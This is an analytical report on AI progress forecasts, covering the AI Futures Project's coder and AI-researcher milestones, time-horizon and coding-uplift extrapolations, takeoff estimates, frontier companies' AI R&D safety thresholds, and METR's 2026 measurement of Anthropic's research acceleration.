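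The estimate looks too high given a simple limit. If coding takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and nothing else changes, infinitely fast coding makes the project 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If coding takes half the time, the project becomes twice as fast. For the project to become five times as fast, coding would have to take 80% of the time.

The estimate avoids this limit by also changing how the experiments are run. Suppose a project alternates between five days of coding and five days of experiments, using a fifth of the laboratory's chips. With all the chips, the experiments would take one day, and the cycle would shrink from ten days to six. The project would be only 1.7 times as fast, which would hardly justify stopping four other projects. But if coding takes no time, moving all the chips to one project shortens its cycle from five days to one.

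The laboratory then runs no more experiments than if it had divided its chips among five projects. It gains only if some projects matter much more than others, or if early results help it choose better experiments later. The other effects in the table save compute directly. For example, if agents catch a bug before a run starts, the laboratory doesn't have to repeat the run.

But the time people spend thinking still limits the speedup. If a project used to spend 50% of its time on coding, 30% on experiments, and 20% on discussion and planning, making coding and experiments instant would make it only five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that thinking might become the bottleneck sooner than they expected. By the rules of thumb used earlier, making coding 100 times faster when it fills half of researchers' time gives a labour uplift of 10 and a progress multiplier of about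 3.5, so a fivefold gain is possible but somewhat optimistic.

### Two ways to forecast the date

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder by two methods. The first extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was at that level in early 2025. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months overall from 2019 to 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of four and a half months.

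They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half. Lifland thought six months on real work would be enough, but that this corresponded to ten years on METR's tasks. They then added about four months to their forecasts for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

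The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR built. A curve fitted to past scores predicted that in 2026 AI would do better than about 95% of human attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how much more progress it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder, in months at the 2024 pace. Lifland's median estimates were:

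| Remaining gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Completing projects that take people a long time | 18 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 |
| Learning skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 |
| Working on several connected projects | 1.4 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 |

These add up to about 42 months. The corresponding estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch add up to about 75.

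The first method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The second gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland gave 2030, Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. Lifland did not trust either of his models enough to adopt its date, and later said he was glad he hadn't.

### The argument over the curve

Much of the first method's result came from the assumed shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last, reasoning that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take 40.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

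The table shows how long the trend takes to go from a 15-minute horizon to various longer ones, before any of the other adjustments. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

With the accelerating curve, raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200, the top of Lifland's range, adds only four months. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, and one of its main objections was to this curve. The objection is serious because the curve can produce an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is now or needs to become.

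The forecasters kept an accelerating trend. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen if the doubling time is constant. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Kokotajlo accepted that the change could also come as a sudden jump.

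They did change other parts of the model. In May 2025, Lifland had already moved his results in response to feedback, from 2027 to 2029 for the first method and from 2028 to 2030 for the second. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how the code estimated AI's speedup of software progress at intermediate points. In their example, AI makes software progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early.

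The AI Futures Project also found that its old model had ignored diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even as discoveries got harder. With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 model predicted the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with an accelerating trend. Smaller gains from AI before the milestone accounted for about two of those years. New estimates about time horizons, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experiment compute each added about a year.

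### Why the automated coder replaced it

The December model also made the automated coder its headline milestone. Working alone, an automated coder would be as productive at coding as the human coders of late 2025 would be without AI.

| | Superhuman coder | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The company's best coders | The whole coding staff, without AI |
| Speed | 30 times faster at each task | No requirement |
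| Number of agents | 30 for each human researcher | Enough to replace the staff |
| Compute allowed | 5% of the company's | 5% of the company's |

The AI Futures Project said only that the new milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement. There is a good case for the change, because the old definition combined whether AI can do the work with how efficiently it can do it. A company could stop employing human coders well before it could run 30 superfast agents for every researcher.

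AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated the definition as a choice in which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This choice is easier to imagine than a comparison with coders who have no AI, but it isn't quite the same test. An AI that needed 20% of the company's compute to replace the engineers would break the 5% limit, but the company might still prefer it to them.

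Choosing between AI and engineers also differs from measuring how much AI helps. Suppose AI makes a company's coders five times as productive but can't do an essential tenth of the work. The company would keep its engineers, because losing AI would only return it to its old pace, while losing the engineers would leave nobody to do the last tenth and projects would stop. It therefore wouldn't have an automated coder.

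### From time horizons to coding uplift

At first the new model also relied on time horizons. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had released a new version of its measurements and new models had continued the fast recent trend. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

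That last change exposed a weakness of the method, since nobody knows what horizon is long enough. The rate of growth is uncertain too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that a constant doubling time would push back his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if each doubling took four months.

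A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or decades, provided they were easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. METR's measurements also get more expensive as the tasks get longer, because it has to pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up on these measurements by 2027.

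He had already written that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, if anyone measured it regularly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made it their preferred method. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. If *U* is uplift now, *V* is the uplift that an automated coder would bring and *T* is the doubling time, the wait is

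*T* × log₂((*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
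| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Target is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target matters much less here than in the old method. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Lifland's 2025 range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, and going from the bottom to the top of that range adds more than five years even at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

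Present uplift is harder to establish. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of open-source developers, but warned that the study probably missed the people and tasks that benefited most (METR 2026). Some developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Surveys of Anthropic staff in April 2026 gave an uplift of 4, though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa calculates that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies an uplift above 2 for researchers' work as a whole, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

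The doubling time relies even more on surveys. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. But the first figure was a median among 30 heavy users, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

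One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update objected that no amount of uplift shows that AI can work without coders. One response was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift indicates how much is left. If people do only the twentieth of the old work that AI can't do, uplift can reach 20. This makes uplift a reasonable guide to progress, but the last twentieth could still take a long time. The reader later pointed out that the best coders might get far past an uplift of 32 before any manager was ready to do without them.

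### The forecasts in 2026

Unlike the simple formula, the AI Futures Project's full model has uplift growing faster as AI approaches full automation of coding, and it includes changes in compute, staff and the pace of research. The project also combines uplift with two other methods. One is the old extrapolation of time horizons. The other predicts the leading AI company's revenue from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. This method also relies on a guess about how much revenue an automated coder would bring.

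| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this. The ranges are very wide. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

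All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed the inputs for each method. They acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his. Readers also doubted the revenue method because sales can grow without AI getting closer to working alone.

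### How closely events followed the scenario

Another check is to compare events with the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in February that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

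The measures behind the average varied widely. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the February grade mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction in February and later passed it. Uplift is the more relevant measure for dating an automated coder, so an overall grade of 75% probably made the scenario look closer to schedule than it was.

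In November 2026, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that events were now ahead of the scenario. It focused its forecasts on the superhuman AI researcher.

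## The superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which a superhuman coder can leave to people. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced both milestones in April 2025 as steps between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

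### How the definition of a SAR changed

At first, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) had to meet the same 30-fold conditions for speed and number of agents as the superhuman coder, but across a researcher's whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that OpenBrain could meet these conditions in 2027 by running 200,000 copies of a model on 5% of its compute. Together, the copies would match 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million top researchers.

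In December 2025 the AI Futures Project dropped both 30-fold conditions. A SAR now only has to match what the company's own research staff could do if every member were as good as the best one. The project also split the job into coding and research taste, which matters more than coding once experiment compute runs short. A SAR must qualify as an automated coder using 5% of the company's compute, and match the research taste of that hypothetical staff using 1%. The compute allowance for taste is smaller because companies currently devote less labour to choosing experiments than to coding.

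Suppose an AI works as well as a company's best researcher but no faster, and the company can run just enough copies to replace its staff. The AI is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) under the December definition but not under the April one. An AI that codes brilliantly but chooses experiments only as well as a median researcher isn't a SAR under either definition.

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described a SAR more simply. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so the company might prefer the AI and still get better results by keeping a few people to catch its mistakes. The December definition requires human researchers to be obsolete, and in that case they wouldn't be yet.

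### How far above the best researcher?

How capable a SIAR must be depends on how much better the best human researcher is than the median one. In the April definition, the gaps are ratios. If the best researcher is worth *k* median ones, a SIAR is worth *k*² of the best.

To estimate such a ratio, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The question was how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25, of which research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Used as *k*, these answers give the following scale:

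| | All research skills | Research taste alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Best researcher | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| SIAR | 244 | 34 |
| SIAR compared with the best researcher | 39 times | 11 times |

The figure of 39 only illustrates the definition. It rests on a very small sample of eight people, who estimated a company's research progress, which also depends on its chips, whereas the definition concerns the value of a researcher's labour before a shortage of chips limits it. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, making progress 6.25 times as fast with the same chips would take 28 times as much labour. Setting *k* to 28 would put a SIAR almost 800 times above the best researcher.

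It is also unclear what being 39 times as productive as the best researcher would mean in practice. If a laboratory can run 20 experiments a month and one in five of a senior researcher's ideas works, the researcher has four successes a month. An AI that always knew which ideas would work would have 20, only five times as many. To be 39 times as productive, it would also have to find ideas worth about eight times as much each.

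In December 2025, the AI Futures Project switched to measuring research ability in standard deviations. It imagines drawing researchers from endless parallel Earths and calculating the share an AI surpasses. If a company's best researcher is one in a thousand, that person is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is 9.3 above. Only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would be that good. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no data on people can show what such a researcher would achieve.

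Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best human at selecting experiments. They saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns among top researchers, and argued that a thousand Earths would probably contain someone much better than anyone alive. They also pointed out that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. These arguments make it unlikely that the best living researcher is as good as any mind could be, but they give little support to 1,000 or any other particular number. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves called the reasoning highly speculative.

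### Milestones beyond AI research

SAR and SIAR cover only one profession, AI research. For general ability, the AI Futures Project uses two other milestones, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Greenblatt had defined TED-AI as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the project adds a practical test. Suppose someone took the AI back to December 2025 and gave it the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It is a TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It needn't automate them all at once, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them with half the country's AI compute.

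An ASI must exceed the best human in the same 95% of jobs by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. The median is that of an imaginary workforce in which everyone who has taken the SAT, an American university entrance test, has been trained for the job. If the actual workforce were used, the standard would depend on how many people had entered each profession and how capable they were.

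The test for TED-AI doesn't quite match its definition. An AI that could replace the ordinary staff in 95% of remote jobs would probably pass, even if it didn't match the top expert in any of them. An AI that equaled the best mathematicians and programmers would fail if it couldn't learn an employer's business well enough to keep a job.

To forecast TED-AI and ASI, the project converts skill at AI research into general ability, and it says this conversion is very rough. Some critics doubt that a SAR would lead to a TED-AI so easily.

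### From human years to months

In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute. They then divided that time by how much they expected AI to speed up the work.

| Step | Human-only years | Progress multiplier, start to end | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
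| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

For the first step, they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, because it is hard to guess which skills AI will acquire last. They gave a 25% chance that it would lack only some new training environments, which human engineers could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the training would also need much more compute, and a 30% chance that the gap was a scientific problem, for example because researchers must learn from less data than coders. They estimated that people would need about five years to close either of those gaps. If there was a gap, their overall median for closing it was four years.

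In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work gets done. The first of the four human-only years takes about two months and the last about two and a half weeks, and all four together take 0.4 calendar years. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the median to about 0.3 years. With the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, this puts the SAR in July.

The second step is longer because research gets harder as more of it is done. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the field would have done ten years' worth of research when AI matched the median researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a SAR, which would increase the total by half, to 15 years. The gap from a SAR to a SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow by half two more times, to 22.5 and then 33.75 years, or about 19 years beyond the SAR. If the gap between the median researcher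 and a SAR took ten years instead of five, the total would double each time, and the SIAR would take 60 years more than the SAR.

They put ASI about one and a half times as far beyond the SIAR as the SIAR is beyond the SAR. Most of this extra distance comes from having to surpass the best people in the whole field instead of one company, and the rest comes from extending the AI's ability from research to everything else. Their simulation gave a median of 95 human-only years and an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million, although they thought the top of that range was probably too high.

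The median date for ASI was April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder. That gap is longer than the sum of the median calendar times for the three steps because any step could take far longer than its median. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the first two steps to take longer, with medians of 0.55 years and one year.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only estimates add up to well over a century, so the short takeoff depends on very large multipliers. The steps in the table total 118 years, which would take about 24 calendar years if the multiplier stayed at 5. The human-only estimates are also hard to check, because people will never spend 95 years trying to turn a SIAR into an ASI without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that AI may eventually make discoveries people never could, which would make the multiplier infinite,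 and they weren't sure how to handle that.

### Why the multiplier was 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's multiplier by three methods, which gave 417, 26 and 24.

The first method started with their multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder and multiplied it by seven more factors, such as 1.5 to 3 for stopping failed experiments early and 2 to 8 for the better judgement that many more researchers would bring. The result was 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They felt this was too high.

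The second method started with a simpler case, in which every researcher works 30 times faster but the company gets no more chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which gives a net speedup of about 7 times (30 × 22%). Their formula gives 26% rather than 22%, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

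They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. They used 2.5, the square root of the survey's 6.25, because a real company's staff already includes both median and better researchers. Finally, they roughly halved the result because copies of one AI may share blind spots.

The third method used an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would go if each employee had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their average answer was about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert from overall progress to software progress, then multiplied the result by the same 2.5.

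They trusted the second and third methods more than the first, and chose 25 because those two gave such similar answers. But the agreement is weak evidence, since both methods include the same factor of 2.5 and otherwise rely on a few people's guesses.

The third survey also supports the doubts about the first method. When the same employees estimated individual sources of speed-up, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, the combined speed-up averaged 14, nearly three times their direct estimate. People may overestimate a total when they estimate its parts and multiply them. This is a good reason to reject the figure of 417, but it also casts doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which came from the same kind of calculation.

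For the SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the remaining gains would come mostly from taste. They squared the survey's 3.25 to get about 10, which raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. For ASI, they estimated a further 18-fold increase, then reduced it to eightfold to allow for diminishing returns, which gave 2,000.

### Improvement through taste alone

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this calculation with one based on how research taste improves. Better taste yields more progress from the same experiments, and the resulting software progress produces AI with better taste. The project calls this loop a taste-only singularity if it can keep accelerating without more compute or better coding.

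Whether it accelerates depends on *b*, the time that each doubling of the progress multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* is below 1, the doublings get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| *b* | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |

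With *b* at 0.7, all later doublings would happen within 20 months if AI had no limits. In reality, the loop would slow down as AI approached the limits of intelligence.

The April 2025 forecast had implied a *b* of about 0.7. In terms of *r*, the returns to research effort,

*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The forecast used values of *r* between 1.56 and 2.77, which put *b* between 0.78 and 0.64.

The December model replaces 1/*r* with the rate at which ideas get harder to find divided by the rate at which better taste makes up for it. The second rate depends on how much more valuable a top researcher's chosen experiments are than a median researcher's, and on how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows. With Lifland's median settings, the two rates are 0.315 and 0.248, so

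*b* = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from April to its new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. It based this estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. This method is better than working backwards from a guess about human-only years, as the April forecast did. But skills that researchers have measured for years tend to have clear scores, and taste may improve more slowly because it is harder to score.

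Results varied widely around the median. In 38% of simulations, *b* was below 1, so there was a taste-only singularity. In 17%, *b* was below 0.7, making takeoff at least as fast as in the April forecast. Fast takeoffs were more common when the earlier milestones came early. Among simulations that reached the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a *b* below the April value.

Progress continues even without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps buying chips and its AI keeps getting better at coding. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's help with designing and producing chips.

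In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues revised their estimates of research taste after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, which was developing a test of it. Lifland raised the estimated advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7-fold to 4-fold and assumed that AI taste would improve slightly faster. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research problems whose answers P-Zero could check. Success on such problems may not carry over to choosing a research direction whose value will take a year to become clear.

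The same update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs for another reason. A developer usually has to retrain a model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, and the earlier version had left out that delay.

### The November 2026 forecast

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose August median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

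The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues used the assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood Research's rules of thumb, that requires software progress to be about twice as fast and labour about 3.7 times as productive.

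They then forecast the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Expected arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
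| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if a software intelligence explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The second method gives July or September, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about its inputs. The third gives December if staff reports of earlier uplift are accurate, and July if AI hardly helped a year ago. The SAR arrives sooner in that case because the same speed-up must have happened in less time.

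Most of these methods extend a recent trend without allowing for AI to speed it up further, so their dates could be too late. However, staff may overestimate their own uplift. Several methods also rely on information from a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the data came from different laboratories.

The filtered simulations include further acceleration. In the median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. This gave later dates, because in most of the simulations it excluded, the speed-up had grown faster between those months.

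A more basic weakness of filtering is that it assumes the model is sound and that some of its inputs simply had unusual values. The model itself may be wrong. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the inputs and the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion about why the model had given such a low probability. Until they know, there is little reason to trust a date as precise as February 2027.

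Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if, without any effort to slow down, nothing close to a SAR had arrived by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that growth in experiment compute probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If it explains more than METR allowed for, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the forecasts that start from that figure are too early.

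## Company thresholds and measured acceleration

AI companies have written similar milestones into their safety policies. Reaching a threshold commits the company to some precaution, so each threshold needs a definition that the company can check against its own models. Anthropic's first test for AI R&D compared AI with a junior employee. By July 2026 the test was the pace of the company's progress, and METR then spent eleven weeks measuring that pace.

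### From a junior employee to a doubled pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for AI R&D. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. It would reach the second if it could speed up the growth of effective compute enough to fit two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year over that period, so two years' growth at that rate would be roughly 1,000-fold.

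Anthropic clarified a later version of the second threshold in April 2026 after readers found it unclear. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions set by Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

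The new baseline is stricter because the fastest sustained rate is higher than the average. The second condition excludes a company that doubles its pace by buying chips. Unlike the employee test, a measured pace can only show acceleration that has already begun. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by counting a doubling that it expects.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also have two levels each:

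| Policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI doubles the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | AI automates all of AI R&D, or sustains five times the pace of 2024 for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI speeds up progress substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 | AI automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

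Doubling the pace of progress was Anthropic's higher threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one. OpenAI's higher threshold is far above that. By Redwood Research's rule of thumb, doubling the pace of overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5x, and increasing it fivefold requires about 34x.

The thresholds also differ in what they commit a company to do. In 2025 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2026 policy commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap at the automated R&D threshold. This is a weaker promise, because a company can pursue a goal without achieving it.

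### Anthropic's own estimates

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In a review that May, METR accepted the conclusion but said the report's evidence didn't establish it. The survey had too few people and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up R&D before fully automating it. METR agreed about the risk mainly because better evidence had since come from its own tests and from the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

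In April, Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview had put the acceleration due to AI well short of a sustained doubling, and found it mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Staff had reported a fourfold uplift, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that estimate. By its rule of thumb, a 40-fold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. But Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood's analysis, guessed that the real uplift was only about 1.55-fold. He and Anthropic therefore agreed that progress hadn't doubled, but for different reasons: Anthropic thought a large uplift had little effect, while Greenblatt thought the uplift was small.

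By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

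### How METR measured the pace

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its own analyses of AI speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

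METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds the index by fitting S-shaped curves to many benchmark scores at once, which gives an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Fitting the scores together makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, provided other models took both, and lets the index keep rising after models have mastered the older benchmarks.

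Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

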